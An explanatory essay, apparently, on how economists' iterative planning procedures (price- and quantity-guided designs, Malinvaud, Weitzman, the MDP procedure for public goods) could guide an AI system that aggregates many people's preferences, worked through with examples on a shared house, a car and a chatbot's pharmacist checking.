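# What iterative planning procedures teach about aggregating many people's preferences through AI

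## Planning procedures and the problem of one AI serving many people

An iterative planning procedure is a method for making one decision for many people when the planner lacks information that only those people have. The planner makes a proposal, each person answers with a small piece of what they know, and the planner revises the proposal until the answers give no reason to change it further. Economists developed these procedures between the 1930s and the 1980s, mostly for national economies. The same problem now arises when a single AI system sets a policy for many people, each of whom knows only their own values.

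Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a house that Ana, Ben and Carla share, and must choose one schedule for all three. The heating runs four hours each evening, and each extra hour would add €6 a week to the bill. The system has no record of how much anyone minds the cold, so it sends them the current schedule and asks how much each would pay per week for one more hour. Ana answers €5, Ben €3, and Carla, who is out most evenings, €0. The total of €8 is more than the hour costs, so the system moves to five hours and charges Ana €4 and Ben €2. It then asks about a sixth hour. The answers are €4, €1 and €0, which total less than €6, so the system stops at five hours.

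In the house example, the AI system is the *center*, the party that makes and revises proposals. In the economics literature the center is a planning office, while in the AI case it is an AI system or the company operating it. Ana, Ben and Carla are the *principals*, the people whose preferences the center should serve (economists write "units", "agents" or "consumers"). The schedule and question the center sends and the sums the principals send back are *messages*, and one exchange of messages is a *round*. The *stopping rule* in this example is to halt when the sums together no longer exceed the cost of another hour.

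Each answer gives a *marginal value*, which is how much of some tradable good a principal would give up for a little more of the thing being decided. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. The tradable good, which in the house is money, is called the *numeraire*, and it serves as both the unit of measurement and the form of any compensation.

Five hours is a *Pareto optimum*, meaning that no other schedule, whatever the payments among the three, would make one of them better off without making another worse off. It would still have been one if the system had split the €6 equally, but Carla would have paid €2 for an hour she has no use for. A result is *individually rational* if it leaves no participant worse off than at the start, so the equal split would not have been individually rational. Many other splits are (Ana could pay anywhere from €3 to €5), and Pareto optimality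 doesn't determine which to choose.

The house is an easy case because the decision is a number of hours, money is available, and the three people can say roughly what an hour is worth to them. Developers of a large AI model face choices without these advantages, such as how readily a chatbot should answer questions about drug doses. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of decision-makers typically make these choices centrally. Yet many other people have preferences about them, from whether to build a system for a given use to what objective to train it on.

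Developers do gather outside opinion through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask who does the judging, by what criteria, and how the judgments are combined in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They call the outcome when judges differ "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". In a planning procedure, the rule for combining answers is at least transparent.

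### From the quarrel over socialism to Malinvaud

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no prices for them, and so no rational way to decide how to use them. One possible answer was to write down and solve the equations that an efficient economy must satisfy. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1935 that this was logically possible but "humanly impracticable", as Denis (2014) recounts in *Economic calculation*.

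Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that nobody had to solve the equations on paper. A planning board could announce prices, see what enterprises wanted to buy and sell, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat. Lange took it for granted that this trial and error would converge on the solution.

Hayek made his best-known argument after that reply, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He held that economists had mistaken the problem, because no single mind ever has the data from which their calculations start. The people on the spot are the ones who know about an idle machine or a half-empty ship. Much of this knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, since statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices get round the difficulty because they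 convey so little information. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that they must economize on it, not whether a source of supply has closed or a new use has appeared.

Hayek meant this as an argument against central boards, but it can also serve as a guide to designing one. A center that asks people for their marginal values does not have to collect the circumstances behind them. Ben's €3 already reflects his draughty room and his budget, so the heating system does not require information about either. The argument still counts against any procedure so slow that circumstances change before it stops. This objection is important because, in Hayek's view, economic problems arise only because things change.

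Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, credits Hayek with the idea that economists should compare institutions as mechanisms for communication, and Leonid Hurwicz with leading the mathematical response. In 1960, Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages to each other or to a "message center", and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007). Both a market and the heating system fit that definition. In the same year, Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz described Lange's kind of price adjustment in precise mathematical terms.

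The French economist Edmond Malinvaud then set out what a planning procedure ought to achieve, in *Decentralized Procedures for Planning* (1967). The work had a practical origin. Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, traces a major part of it to a 1960 meeting at the French planning office about what the office should tell state-owned enterprises and what it should learn from them. In Malinvaud's model the center wants to

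maximize u(x) subject to x ≤ w + y₁ + … + yₘ,

where x lists the amounts of each good for final use, w lists the resources available at the start, and yₖ is the net output of enterprise k. Each yₖ must come from a set Yₖ of production plans that the enterprise can actually carry out. Enterprise k knows Yₖ and the center does not. The center sends out prices, the enterprises send back production plans, and the exchange repeats until the center has the plan that makes u as large as possible.

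Malinvaud wanted such a procedure to be well defined, monotone and convergent, and preferably finite. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, give the meanings of the first three:

- Well defined: every calculation that the procedure calls for has a solution, and the result is a plan the economy could carry out.
- Monotone: the value of u never falls from one round to the next.
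- Convergent: as the rounds go on without limit, u approaches u*, the upper limit of what feasible plans can achieve.

A finite procedure goes further and reaches the optimum after a limited number of rounds.

Monotonicity matters because a real center will nearly always stop early. If every round yields a feasible plan at least as good as the last, stopping after four rounds still leaves people with the gains from those four. The original Arrow–Hurwicz process lacks this property. Albert and Hahnel note that it converges to an optimum if returns diminish throughout the economy, but that none of the plans along the way are feasible. A center that stopped it early would have no plan it could carry out.

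Andreff observes that the list omits speed and cost. A procedure can meet every requirement on it and still need far more rounds than anyone would tolerate. According to Andreff, Malinvaud thought that a realistic procedure could last only a few rounds, with a limited set of numbers from each participant.

### Convergence, communication and honesty

Whether a procedure is useful depends on whether it converges, how much information people must report, and whether they have reason to report it truthfully.

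Lange assumed convergence, but this needed proof. The French economist Léon Walras had suggested in the nineteenth century that raising prices where demand exceeds supply, and lowering them elsewhere, would gradually bring an economy into balance. According to an essay on Arrow from the Econometric Society, Arrow and Hurwicz realized that this was doubtful in general, but they proved it for several important kinds of economy. A convergence theorem therefore holds only if its assumptions about what people want and what enterprises can do are correct.

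Procedures also differ in how much they require people to report. Mount and Reiter (1974), in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, credit Hayek with distinguishing the problem of describing the best allocation from that of processing scattered information to find it. In the heating case, each person sends one number per round, six numbers in all. If the system instead controlled twenty features of the house, each with five settings, there would be about 95 trillion combinations, too many for anyone to rank. Asking for marginal values around the current proposal takes twenty numbers per person per round, which is still a lot to ask of Carla, who is rarely home.

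Early work on mechanisms focused on how much information and computation they required and set aside people's incentives to answer honestly, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes. Myerson dates the shift to incentives to a 1972 paper by Hurwicz. The same problem can arise in the house. The system split the €2 gain from the fifth hour by charging Ana and Ben each €1 less than they said it was worth. If Ben had said €2 instead of €3, the hour would still have gone ahead and he would have paid €1.50 instead of €2. But if Ana reasons the same way and says €4, their answers add up to exactly the €6 cost, the procedure stops, and both lose an hour they would gladly have paid for.

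Myerson works through a similar failure in a sale, where a rule that looks fair rewards lying. A mediator asks a seller and a buyer what an object is worth to them. If the buyer's answer is higher, the mediator recommends the price halfway between the two. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal probability in each case. Against an honest buyer, a seller who values the object at $0 can expect a profit of $30 by telling the truth and $45 by claiming $80.

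The three questions also affect one another. More rounds may bring the plan closer to the optimum, but they require more answers, and Andreff warns that a procedure that is too burdensome introduces false data.

### Dispersed facts and dispersed values

The early planning models do not carry over to AI unchanged, because they assume that the center already knows society's preferences. Malinvaud represented society's choices by "a utility function which is known by the central agency" (quoted in Albert and Hahnel). Weitzman (1970), in *Iterative Multilevel Planning with Production Targets*, built on Malinvaud's framework and likewise postulated "a welfare function that the planners know". The centers in these models lack technical information, such as how much coal a mill needs to make a given amount of steel. The heating system, by contrast, has information about what an hour costs but lacks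 u.

Hayek recognized both gaps. His 1945 essay describes the problem as making the best use of scattered resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Theorists tended to treat the two separately. For example, Arrow and Hurwicz's *Studies in Resource Allocation Processes* (1978) groups its papers into those on economies with a "single maximand", meaning one quantity to maximize, and those on economies with multiple objectives.

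If every mill reports honestly, the center can combine the reports into one picture of what the country can produce, and then it only has to calculate the plan. Honest reports about values, unlike those about facts, can conflict. Even with exact information about how much Ana wants the heat and how little Carla wants to pay for it, the system still has no u to maximize.

Malinvaud's requirements also no longer apply as stated, since "monotone" and "convergent" are both defined in terms of u. The natural substitutes are that no round leaves any principal worse off and that the rounds approach some Pareto optimum. These are weaker, because many outcomes satisfy them, and which one people get depends on how the gains are divided.

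Checking the answers also becomes harder. Albert and Hahnel suggest that planners can test a manager's report by investigating the enterprise or comparing it with similar ones. Neither method works well on Ben's answer of €3, because a neighbour in an identical room might honestly answer €1.

Economists later built procedures for dispersed values, including the Malinvaud–Drèze–de la Vallée Poussin (MDP) procedure for goods that everyone shares. In Malinvaud's 1968 model, the center did not know consumers' preferences and asked for their marginal values in a numeraire. Someone still had to fix each consumer's share of the total value of goods beforehand. Andreff writes that Malinvaud assumed the ethical issues had been resolved before planning began.

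Other versions contain the same choice in a less visible place. Lange described an economy in which people choose neither their goods nor their jobs, and conceded that in such an economy "the accounting reflects the preferences of the bureaucrats". Albert and Hahnel consider inferring society's objective from shop prices, which gives more weight to people with more to spend.

Preference training for AI models rests on a comparable assumption. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the standard methods assume that people's comparisons reflect a single true reward function, with some noise. Under that assumption, a disagreement between Ana and Carla is measurement error.

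## Choosing what the center proposes and what people report

If the center treats the disagreement between Ana and Carla as real rather than as noise, it has to decide what to ask them. Economists developed two main options. In a *price-guided* procedure, the center announces prices and people report the quantities they would choose. In a *quantity-guided* procedure, the center proposes quantities and people report what a little more or less would be worth to them. Designs also differ in whether the center uses only the latest answers or stores all of them.

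The same small problem can illustrate both kinds. Ana and Ben share a car that is free for ten hours a week (Carla doesn't drive). Unlike the heating, the car can be divided unequally between them. Each starts with five hours and €50, and they can trade hours for money. Another hour is worth €14 to Ana if she has none, and €1 less for every hour she already has, so at five hours her marginal value is €9. Ben's marginal value starts at €8 and falls at the same rate, so at five hours it is €3. The best division gives Ana eight hours and Ben two. Both then value another hour at €6, and together they are €9 a week better off than with the even split. The AI system that manages the car knows none of these values.

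### Announcing prices

Arrow and Hurwicz wrote their version of Lange's trial and error in continuous time, and Hirofumi Uzawa later gave it a form with separate rounds. For each good, the rule is

new price = max(0, old price + ρ × (total demand − supply)).

Everyone receives the same prices, total demand is the sum of their replies, and no price can fall below zero. The center picks a number ρ in advance, which sets how far a price moves for each unit of excess demand. The center needs to remember only the current prices. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* traces this kind of procedure to Enrico Barone, whose proposal Lange and Abba Lerner later elaborated.

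Suppose the car system starts at €2 an hour with ρ = 0.25. Ana says she would take 12 hours and Ben says he would take 6. Their total of 18 hours exceeds the 10 available by 8, so the price rises by 0.25 × 8, to €4. Ana now asks for 10 hours and Ben for 4, and the excess of 4 hours raises the price to €5. Each further round halves the remaining distance to €6, the price at which Ana asks for 8 hours and Ben for 2.

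In 1968 Malinvaud proposed a proportional version for distributing consumer goods, which Andreff sets out:

new price ÷ old price − 1 = a × (total demand ÷ supply − 1).

If a = 0.5 and demand is 80% above supply, the price rises by 40%. Each person can spend at most a fixed share R of the value of everything available.

Both rules need answers that change gradually as the price changes. Dirickx and Jennergren (1979), in *Systems Analysis by Multilevel Methods*, point out that answers to linear problems can jump instead. For example, suppose a bakery can make 100 loaves a day, 50 cakes, or any mixture in which one cake replaces two loaves. If a cake sells for slightly more than two loaves, the most profitable plan is 50 cakes, and if it sells for slightly less, 100 loaves. At exactly two loaves, every mixture earns the same, so the bakery could answer with any of them. A center that wants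 50 loaves and 25 cakes therefore can't find a price that reliably gets that answer.

### Remembering earlier answers

George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe solved this problem around 1960 by having the center keep old answers and mix them. Once the bakery has answered "50 cakes" at one price and "100 loaves" at another, the center knows that half of each plan, 25 cakes and 50 loaves, must also be possible. Malinvaud's 1967 procedure extends the idea to a whole economy that need not be linear. Each round has four steps:

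1. The center announces prices.
2. Each enterprise replies with the production plan that earns it the most at those prices.
3. The center adds each reply to its file on that enterprise. It treats every weighted average of the filed plans as possible, and calculates which overall plan makes u largest with the available resources.
4. The rates at which goods substitute for one another in that plan become the next prices.

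The exchange can stop when the enterprises' replies match the plan the center has already calculated. The filed plans and their mixtures form an *inner approximation* of the true set of possibilities, which grows with each reply. If mixtures of possible plans are themselves possible, the approximation lies entirely inside the true set, and the center can carry out any plan in it. A bakery that must buy a special oven before it bakes its first cake doesn't meet this condition, since it can't buy half an oven.

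In Weitzman's procedure, the center starts with a generous guess about what each enterprise can do, one that excludes nothing the enterprise could achieve. It calculates the best plan from that guess and sends each enterprise a target. An enterprise that can't meet its target replies with a plan that goes as far toward it as possible, and with the rates at which it could trade one good for another near that plan. The center then rules out the target and everything else beyond the limit implied by the reported plan and rates, and recalculates.

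Suppose the center believes that the bakery could make up to 100 loaves and 50 cakes on the same day, and sets a target of 80 loaves and 40 cakes. The bakery replies that it can make 80 loaves and 10 cakes, and that each extra cake costs it two loaves. If y lists the amounts in the reply and π the trade-off rates, every possible plan y′ must satisfy

π·y′ ≤ π·y.

For the bakery, this means loaves + 2 × cakes can't exceed 80 + 2 × 10 = 100. The target comes to 160, so the center will never issue it again. The remaining possibilities form an *outer approximation*, which contains all the true possibilities and shrinks toward them.

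One reply gave the center a complete description of the bakery, whereas the inner approximation took two. Weitzman expected this advantage to matter more with many goods, because shapes in more than two dimensions typically have far fewer flat faces than corners. A 20-dimensional cube has 40 faces and about a million corners. He therefore hoped that his procedure would need fewer rounds, although each might require harder calculations.

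With an inner approximation, the center at first underestimates what is possible and its plans improve as the approximation grows, whereas with an outer approximation it overestimates and has to lower its expectations. Dirickx and Jennergren show how close the two approaches are in linear problems by comparing Dantzig–Wolfe with Benders' algorithm, in which each reply adds a restriction to the center's calculation. Using Benders on a problem is equivalent to using Dantzig–Wolfe on its *dual*, a related problem in which prices and quantities change places.

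In the outer approach, if the center wrongly believes that the bakery can't make more than 30 cakes, it will never set a higher target, so the bakery will have no occasion to correct it. Weitzman considered a combined procedure in which an enterprise that could meet its target would also report a more profitable plan. He left it undeveloped because he thought that enterprises don't usually volunteer that they could do better. An AI system that starts from a draft that is too narrow could have the same problem if it asks people only for objections.

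Both approaches rely on a known objective u. The car system doesn't have one, but it can still ask fewer questions by storing answers. If Ben says an hour is worth €3 to him when he has five, the system can infer that he won't give one up for €2, as long as his tastes stay the same and each hour he loses makes the remaining ones more valuable to him.

### Proposing quantities

Malinvaud's 1968 work also contains a quantity-guided procedure. The center sends each person a proposed bundle, starting with that person's share R of every good. Each person replies with a marginal value π for every good. For each good, the center averages these values, weighting each by the person's share, and moves the good toward those who value it more than the average π̄:

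change in person i's amount = α × Rᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄).

The center fixes the step size α in advance. Because the shares add up to one, the changes add up to zero, and the center never proposes allocating more than is available. People who receive more of a good pay the average value for it, and people who give some up are paid that value. A further adjustment in the numeraire brings the value of each person's bundle back toward their share of the total.

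In the car example, suppose each share is ½ and α is 1. Ana reports €9 and Ben reports €3, so the average is €6. Ana gains 1 × ½ × 3 = 1.5 hours and pays Ben €9 for them. In the next round, Ana has 6.5 hours and reports €7.50, while Ben has 3.5 hours and reports €4.50. The average is still €6, so Ana gains another 0.75 hours for €4.50.

After two rounds, Ana has 7.25 hours and €36.50, and Ben has 2.75 hours and €63.50. The further adjustment in money is zero in both rounds because the average has not changed. They have gained €8.44 of the possible €9. If they continue, Ana's share approaches eight hours and Ben's two, and Ana's total payment approaches €18. The price rule leads to the same hours and payment.

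Stephen Marglin and Geoffrey Heal designed similar rules for production. In Heal's 1969 procedure, the center proposes how to divide inputs among firms. Each firm reports how much it could produce with its share and how much a little more of each input would add. The center then moves inputs toward the firms where they would add the most.

Arrow (1975), in *Quantity Adjustments in Resource Allocation*, analysed Marglin's version, in which the center divides a single resource among several uses. Each use's share rises or falls according to the difference between its marginal productivity and the average. Arrow showed that total output grows at a rate equal to the number of uses multiplied by the variance of their marginal productivities. Progress is therefore fastest when the reported productivities differ most, and it stops when they are equal. The car example follows the same pattern, with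 a gain of €6.75 in the first round and €1.69 in the second.

When each activity uses several resources at once, a simple average is no longer enough. Arrow showed that the center has to run a regression, a statistical fit of the activities' marginal benefits to the amounts of each resource they use at the margin. The regression coefficients serve as provisional prices, and the part of an activity's marginal benefit that these prices don't explain determines how far the center expands or cuts that activity.

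*Two-Level Planning* (Kornai and Liptak, 1965) used a different revision rule for quantities. *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions* (Kornai, 1967) explains that the method partly imitates "counter-planning" in Hungary, in which industries replied to the planning board's draft with proposed changes. The center tells each sector how much to supply and how much material and labour it may use. The sector calculates its best plan and returns a *shadow price* for each of these limits. The shadow price of labour, for instance, is the extra foreign currency the sector could earn with one more unit of labour.

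Kornai and Liptak revised the quotas using *fictitious play*, a method from game theory in which each side responds to the average of the other side's past moves. For each resource, the center finds the sector with the highest average shadow price so far and provisionally gives it the entire supply. It then averages that allocation with all the earlier ones and sends out the result as the new quotas.

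With the car, the system would start from the even split, provisionally give Ana all ten hours, and propose the average of the two, which is 7.5 hours for Ana and 2.5 for Ben. Its next proposals would give Ana 8.33 hours and then 8.75, so the fourth would be further from the best division than the third. (Kornai and Liptak designed the method for linear problems, but the averaging works the same way here.)

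Dirickx and Jennergren explain that this design uses less computer memory because the center keeps running averages instead of a growing list of restrictions. Each round also produces an upper and a lower bound on the best possible result, so the center can see how much improvement might remain.

However, a shadow price may hold only near the quota for which the sector calculated it. Lacaze considered this the main difficulty with the method and, in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures* (1978), proposed two alternatives that use each price only within the range where it is valid.

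### Stopping early

The designs leave a center in very different positions if it has to stop before the exchange is complete.

| Design | Center sends | Center receives | Center keeps | Result of stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow–Hurwicz | Prices | Quantities wanted | Current prices | Requests that may exceed supply |
| Dantzig–Wolfe; Malinvaud 1967 | Prices | Most profitable plans | All past plans | Best feasible mixture so far |
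| Weitzman | Targets | Feasible plans and trade-off rates | Limits learned so far | Targets that may be out of reach |
| Kornai and Liptak | Quotas | Shadow prices | Running averages | A feasible division, perhaps worse than the last |
| Heal 1969 | Input allotments | Outputs and marginal productivities | Current allotments | A feasible plan, better than the last |
| Malinvaud 1968, quantity version | Personal bundles | Marginal values | Current bundles and shares | A division that matches supply |

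In the car example, after two rounds of the price rule, Ana and Ben request a total of 14 hours, but only ten are available. The system could scale both requests down in proportion, giving Ana about 7.1 hours and Ben 2.9, which in this case is close to the best division. But the scaling is an extra rule, and anyone who expects it has a reason to ask for more than they want.

Averaging past requests is another possible repair. The mathematicians Nesterov and Shikhman proved that in their price-adjustment scheme, averages of past consumption clear the market. But this takes time. In the car example, the average request over the first two rounds is still 16 hours. In the worst case, the number of price updates their scheme needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so cutting the error to a tenth can take a hundred times as many updates.

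The outer approach is easier to fix. Weitzman noted that his center could stop at any point and choose the best mixture of the feasible plans that enterprises had already reported, as long as at least one such mixture was feasible for the whole economy. Stopping later would then never give a worse plan than stopping earlier. He also thought a real planning office could stop once its targets were no longer too tight, because the limits on what an enterprise can produce are rarely exact.

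Malinvaud's quantity rule always divides exactly what is available, but its steps must be small enough. With α = 4, the first revision would move six hours to Ana and leave Ben with minus one hour. The adjustment that holds people to their shares can also make someone worse off when average values change. To make every round acceptable to everyone, the center would have to drop or modify that adjustment, and the final division would then depend more on the path of revisions.

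### Personal proposals and the difficulty of the questions

A price-guided center can send everyone the same message, while a quantity-guided center must prepare a separate bundle for each person. According to Andreff, this makes Malinvaud's quantity version more work for the center. An AI system could write personal proposals with far less effort than a 1960s planning office, but people would still find them harder to judge than a common price. Ana can easily check that Ben faces the same price as she does, but she can't judge her own bundle without also seeing his.

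The quantity questions may be easier to answer. Ana has to compare every possible number of hours to say how many she would take at €4 each, but she only has to think about a small change to her current week to say what another hour is worth when she has five. Arrow makes the same argument about activity managers, who have to find the best plan overall to answer a price question but only need to know about production near the present level to answer a marginal one. He concluded that quantity adjustment requires no more information than price adjustment, and possibly less, but that the center has to do more computation.

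Weitzman was also cautious about what people can report. He argued that even managers know only a small part of what their enterprise could efficiently produce, although they can work out the relevant part if asked in practical terms. He decided against asking for the feasible plan geometrically closest to the target, because a manager might have little idea what that meant.

The comparison could come out differently for consumers. People often decide how much to buy at a posted price, but they seldom have to say how much they would pay for slightly more of something they already have. A center can make the task easier by attaching a price to a draft and asking only whether people want more or less. If the car system asks Ana and Ben whether they would like more than five hours, both will say yes. If it asks whether they would like more or fewer at €6 an hour, Ana will choose more and Ben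 fewer. Their answers show which way to adjust each person's hours, but not by how much.

Heal's second procedure, from 1971, also mixes prices with quantities. The center can send enterprises both resource allotments and a common price, and enterprises only need to improve on their current position, not find the best one. Albert and Hahnel report that this procedure can find a local optimum even when larger-scale production is more efficient, a case that purely price-guided and purely quantity-guided procedures can't handle.

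An AI system can ask a person either kind of question. "How much of this would you want at this price?" works for things people can have in different amounts, such as hours with a car or time on a computer. It also suits software that can calculate its own best reply. Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, used this approach to coordinate computational agents in routing several goods through a network. The allocation came from computing the equilibrium prices of an artificial economy.

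Asking people "Which way would you move this draft?" is closer to the quantity-guided designs, and it also works for texts and settings that have no obvious price. But the reply has to include a trade-off. If someone replies "Make the warnings shorter," a chatbot's developer learns which direction they prefer but has no way to weigh it against a request for longer ones. The developer would also learn what the person wants in return from a reply such as "Shorter warnings are fine if the dose limits stay." Weitzman wrote that even "mere verbal descriptions" would do if they conveyed the true terms of the trade-off.

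The problem of personal proposals is reversed when everyone must share the same outcome, such as a chatbot's policy on drug doses. The center can show everyone the same draft, but if it used prices instead, it would need a different price for each person to get them all to choose the same policy. Masahiko Aoki's procedure, which Albert and Hahnel also describe, therefore uses prices for goods that people consume separately and quantities for goods that they share.

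## Running a procedure for a decision that everyone shares

A chatbot's policy on drug doses differs from hours with a car because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If the chatbot adds a warning to every answer about paracetamol, Ana can read it without taking anything away from Ben. The economist Paul Samuelson defined shared goods by this property in 1954, and economists now call it *non-rivalry*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, most economists add a second property, *non-excludability*, which means that nobody can keep another person from consuming the good. A good with both properties, such as national defence, is a *public good*.

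People can't each choose their own amount of a public good. Citizens disagree about how much defence they want, but they all get the same level. Ben may prefer answers without warnings, but he gets the warnings anyway.

Access to a chatbot is less public than its policy, because a company can shut out people who don't pay and heavy use can slow the service. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) rates OpenAI's models on a scale where 1 is fully public, and its ratings fall over time from 0.95 to 0.45 for non-rivalry and from 0.85 to 0.25 for non-excludability. But everyone with access still faces the same policy on drug doses, and the calculations below require only non-rivalry.

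Some features don't have to be shared. If each user can choose a chatbot's tone, one person's choice needn't affect anyone else's. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives an example of a single decision that has to hold for a broad group of people: the baseline safety constitution of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other products are built on.

### Samuelson's condition

In the car example, the best division made an hour worth the same to Ana as to Ben. A unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so the center has to compare the unit's cost with the sum of its value to each person.

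If the marginal values add up to more than the marginal cost, the center can raise the level slightly, charge each principal a little less than the change is worth to them, and still cover the cost. If they add up to less, it can lower the level and use the savings to more than compensate everyone. In both cases everyone gains, so the original level was not a Pareto optimum. At a Pareto optimum with a positive level, therefore,

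π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ = c,

where πᵢ is principal i's marginal value and c is the marginal cost. This is *Samuelson's condition*. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* apply it to Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. They have the right size of flat when the amounts that each would give up for a little more space add up to what the space costs.

The condition also follows from a short calculation, which *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) sets out for two people. Hold person 2's utility at some level ū₂ and make person 1 as well off as possible:

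maximize u₁(x, y₁) subject to u₂(x, y₂) = ū₂ and y₁ + y₂ + C(x) = W.

Here x is the level of the public good, y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of money the two people keep, C(x) is the total cost, and W is all the money available. Let μ and λ be the multipliers on the two constraints, which measure how much a slight relaxation of each would help person 1. At the best point,

∂u₁/∂y₁ = λ,

μ × ∂u₂/∂y₂ = λ,

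∂u₁/∂x + μ × ∂u₂/∂x = λ × c.

Dividing the last equation by λ, and using the other two to replace λ on the left, gives

(∂u₁/∂x) ÷ (∂u₁/∂y₁) + (∂u₂/∂x) ÷ (∂u₂/∂y₂) = c.

Each ratio is one person's marginal value. Repeating the calculation for other values of ū₂ produces all the other Pareto optima, so the condition doesn't determine who pays. If people's marginal values depend on how much money they have, the best level of x can also differ between Pareto optima.

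Because the condition adds up amounts of money, someone who cares a great deal counts for more than someone who hardly cares. Developers often leave out how much each person cares. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) considers one classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) that serves many users. Developers who choose the most accurate classifier implicitly assume that a correct answer is worth the same to everyone. According to the paper, choosing this way can lead to very low expected welfare.

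### The MDP procedure

A center can't apply Samuelson's condition directly if it doesn't know the marginal values. At a meeting in Brussels in 1969, Malinvaud presented a solution, and Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin independently presented a very similar one. Drèze and de la Vallée Poussin (1971) titled their paper *A tâtonnement process for public goods*, using the French word for groping that economists also apply to Walras's price adjustments.

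In the resulting MDP procedure, the center announces a level x and each principal i reports a marginal value rᵢ. The center changes the level according to the gap between the sum of the reports and the marginal cost:

rate of change of x = r₁ + … + rₙ − c.

Each principal pays the reported value of the change, less a share δᵢ of the surplus:

rate of payment by i = rᵢ × (rate of change of x) − δᵢ × (rate of change of x)².

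The center sets the shares in advance. None is negative, and they add up to one. Each unit of change in the level yields a surplus equal to the gap, and the level changes at a rate equal to the gap, so the surplus is the gap squared.

These equations describe continuous adjustment. A center that works in separate rounds also needs a step size s:

change in x = s × (r₁ + … + rₙ − c),

payment by i = rᵢ × (change in x) − δᵢ × (r₁ + … + rₙ − c) × (change in x).

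### Three principals and one level of checking

A hospital, a care home and a clinic share a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. They must decide how many hours a day a pharmacist should spend checking its answers and correcting its instructions. The corrections benefit all three, so the number of hours, x, is a public good among them. Each daily hour costs €9,000 a year.

In thousands of euros a year, each principal's utility is

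a·x − x²/2 + money,

where a is 8 for the hospital, 6 for the care home and 4 for the clinic. Another hour is therefore worth a − x. None of the three would pay for even the first hour alone, because it is worth at most €8,000 to the hospital and costs €9,000. Samuelson's condition is 18 − 3x = 9, so the best level is three hours.

The center doesn't know the values of a. It starts at x = 0 with equal shares and a step size of 0.2. The reports of 8, 6 and 4 total 18, which is 9 more than the cost, so x rises by 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 hours.

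At the reported values, the change is worth 14.4 to the hospital, 10.8 to the care home and 7.2 to the clinic, or 32.4 in total. It costs 16.2, which leaves a surplus of 16.2, or 5.4 each. Each pays what the change is worth to it minus 5.4, so the hospital pays 9, the care home 5.4 and the clinic 1.8.

Each principal gains 3.78 rather than 5.4 because the payments use the marginal values at the start of the 1.8-hour step, and those values fall as x rises. This reduces each gain by 1.8² ÷ 2 = 1.62. Smaller steps would reduce this error, and steps that are too large can make someone worse off.

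| Round | Level at start (hours) | Reports | New level (hours) | Payments | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8, 6, 4 | 1.8 | 9, 5.4, 1.8 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6.2, 4.2, 2.2 | 2.52 | 3.6, 2.16, 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 5.48, 3.48, 1.48 | 2.808 | 1.44, 0.86, 0.29 | 0.10 |

Each round closes 60% of the remaining gap to three hours. After three rounds, each principal has gained €4,480 a year, out of the €4,500 it would gain if the rounds continued indefinitely.

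In every round, the hospital pays €5,000 for each hour added, the care home €3,000 and the clinic €1,000. At these personal prices, each would choose three hours. At a common price of €3,000, the hospital would want five hours, the care home three and the clinic one. Economists call personal charges that match marginal benefits *Lindahl taxes*, after the economist Erik Lindahl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a government could set these taxes directly if it could observe people's preferences.

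The MDP procedure produces these payments here only because the marginal values all fall at the same rate and the shares are equal. Different shares would still lead to three hours, but the principals' payments would change.

### Why the budget balances and nobody loses

The shares add up to one, so the principals together pay the total reported value of the change minus the whole surplus:

(r₁ + … + rₙ) × (change in x) − (r₁ + … + rₙ − c) × (change in x) = c × (change in x).

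This is exactly what the change costs, even if some of the reports are false. (If the marginal cost rises during a step, a small shortfall remains, which disappears as the steps get smaller.)

The gain to an individual principal takes one more line. For a small change, principal i receives a benefit worth πᵢ × (change in x). If the report is truthful, rᵢ = πᵢ, so the benefit cancels the first part of the payment and leaves

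δᵢ × (r₁ + … + rₙ − c) × (change in x).

The level always moves in the direction of the gap, so the last two factors have the same sign and their product can't be negative. An honest principal therefore can't lose from a small change, whatever the others report. Tulkens and Zamir (1979), in *Surplus-Sharing Local Games in Dynamic Exchange Processes*, attribute the steady rise in everyone's utility to this sharing of the surplus, and remark that economists had somewhat neglected how to divide it.

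The same rule works when the level is too high. If the pharmacist already worked five hours a day, the reports would be 3, 1 and −1, and the center would cut 1.2 hours. Of the €10,800 saved, the hospital would receive €6,000, the care home €3,600 and the clinic €1,200.

As in the house, an equal split of the cost could leave someone worse off. The clinic would pay €9,000 for three hours of checking that it values at €7,500. Green and Laffont (1978), in *An Incentive Compatible Planning Procedure for Public Good Production*, designed a procedure with preset cost shares and accepted that some people could lose from it. They argued that if the starting position was unfair, there is less reason to insist that nobody end up worse off than they started. Their argument also applies to an AI system whose existing policy favours one group, since under the MDP procedure the others would have to compensate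 that group for any change it dislikes.

### Why it stops only at a Pareto optimum

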